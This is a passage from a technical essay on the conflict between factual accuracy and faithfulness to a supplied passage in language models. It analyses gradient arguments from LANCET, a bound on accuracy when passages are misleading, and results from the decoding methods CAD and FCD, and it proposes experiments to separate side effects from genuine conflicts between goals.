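The argument in *LANCET* is sounder but proves less. Let $g_{\text{fact}}$ and $g_{\text{faith}}$ be the gradients of the factual and faithfulness losses with respect to a layer's activations. If every neuron affected only one of the losses, the dot product of these gradients would be zero. Wang and colleagues assume that its average isn't zero, and correctly conclude that some neurons affect both. They then argue that changing a shared neuron $k$ by a small amount $\Delta h_k$ must disturb faithfulness:

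$$\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{faith}}\approx g_{\text{faith},k}\,\Delta h_k\neq 0.$$

However, an edit that reduces the factual loss can also reduce the faithfulness loss. Suppose that, with respect to one neuron's activation, the gradient of the factual loss is 0.5 and the gradient of the faithfulness loss is 0.2. Lowering the activation by 0.1 reduces the factual loss by 0.05 and the faithfulness loss by 0.02. If the faithfulness gradient were −0.2 instead, the same edit would increase the faithfulness loss by 0.02.

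More generally, a small gradient-descent step on the factual loss, with step size $\eta$, changes the faithfulness loss by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{fact}}\cdot g_{\text{faith}}$. If the dot product is positive, both losses fall, but if it is negative, the faithfulness loss rises. The assumption that the product isn't zero is therefore consistent with both positive and negative transfer. Researchers could measure the product's sign in a real model and check whether it predicts the side effects of small edits. The sign would be a poor guide to the effects of large edits, such as setting a neuron's weights to zero.

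### When even a perfect method has to choose

Some conflicts between factuality and faithfulness come from the supplied passage rather than from the model's neurons. If the passage is misleading, as with the outdated office-holder, there may be no answer that is both true and faithful to it. Huang points out that CAD can make a model more faithful and less accurate on the same question, because it favors tokens that the passage makes more likely, and one of those may be a wrong date.

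This puts a ceiling on any method. If a share $m$ of the passages in a test are misleading, and each answer is a single name, then

$$\text{factual accuracy}+\text{faithfulness}\le 2-m.$$

When half the supplied passages are misleading, a method that is faithful to the passage 90% of the time can be factually accurate at most 60% of the time. A better method can't exceed this limit, but the limit no longer applies if the question specifies whether to answer from the passage or from fact, or if the model gives both answers and identifies which one comes from the passage.

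TruthX's loss on PDTB must come from a side effect of the edit, whether interference with shared neurons, general damage or a change in how the model answers such questions. Misleading passages can't explain the PDTB results, because TruthfulQA has no passages and PDTB questions are about how the parts of a text relate, not which of two conflicting facts is true. The altered facts that Bi and colleagues used all conflict with reality, so their experiment can't distinguish a side effect from a conflict between goals.

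### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

A useful experiment would keep the questions the same and vary the passage:

| Passage | What a loss of right answers after a factual correction would suggest |
|---|---|
| States the true answer, which the model also knows | A side effect, since both standards require the same answer |
| States the true answer, which the model doesn't know (HK-) | Too much reliance on memory, which is harmful by both standards |
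| States a false answer, and the question doesn't specify a standard | Possibly just a conflict of goals |
| States a false answer, and the question asks what the passage says | A side effect, since the question settles which standard applies |
| Doesn't contain the answer | A side effect if the task allows answers from memory |

The HK- row matters most to people who use a model with a search engine, because they add documents mainly to supply missing facts. Random edits of the same size would again be a useful control.

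Researchers have run part of this experiment on CAD. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and four versions of Qwen3, with passages that contradict what the models have memorised and ordinary passages that state the true answer. The scores measure how closely the answers match the passage:

| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages | Right answers broken on ordinary passages |
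|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | – |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 7.1% |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.7% |

CAD gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary sampling got right. The passage and the facts agreed on these questions, so the loss is a true side effect. In earlier tests by Shi and colleagues on older models, using questions with their original passages, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0% but lowered that of an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 from 85.5% to 82.5%. CAD seems to help models that tend to neglect their passages and do some harm to models that already use them well.

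*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example of this harm. The question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model's own answer was Michael Gambon, which the passage confirmed, but CAD changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor. Suppose the model gives Gambon a probability of 0.9 without the passage and 0.6 with it, while Harris goes from 0.01 to 0.1 because the passage mentions the first actor. At $\alpha=1$, Gambon scores $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ and Harris scores $0.1^2/0.01=1$. CAD favors answers whose probability rises when the passage is added, and the probability of an answer that was already almost certain can't rise much.

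Tao and Agrawal avoid much of this harm by ignoring the passage when it barely changes the model's prediction and the model is already confident. Otherwise, they use the ordinary prediction with the passage if it is decisive, and a method like CAD if it is not. Adding these rules to CAD raised average accuracy by 26 to 42 points on sets of helpful, redundant and distracting passages. They chose the cut-offs on the same sets, using one of the three models, so the gain for that model may be overstated.

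FCD, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, takes a different approach. CAD's comparison removes the passage and the instruction to use it at the same time. FCD separates them by comparing the full prompt with two altered ones. One tells the model to ignore the passage, and the other replaces the passage with one from an unrelated question. If $\ell$ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, and $\ell_D$ and $\ell_E$ are its log-probabilities under the two altered prompts, the score is

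$$s=\ell+\gamma_D(\ell-\ell_D)+\gamma_E(\ell-\ell_E).$$

Lee and colleagues set $\gamma_D$ to 1 and $\gamma_E$ to 0.5, so the instruction gets the greater weight. They had found that when the passage agreed with the model's memory, the effect of the instruction fell by 59%, while the effect of the passage fell by only 31%. Strengthening the instruction therefore changes the model's answers mainly when the passage contradicts the model's memory. FCD kept most of CAD's gain on those passages and slightly improved the score on ordinary ones, so much of CAD's side effect was avoidable.

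The same measurements suggest that the row of the experiment with questions about what the passage says is practical. When the passage contradicted the memorised answer, telling the model to ignore the passage instead of using it shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 4 to 4,400, depending on the model. Models therefore respond to being told which standard applies, and a test could check whether they still do so after a factual correction. The papers that introduced SPACE and Lancet don't report such a test, so the methods' joint gains don't show how either would handle a document that contains the answer.
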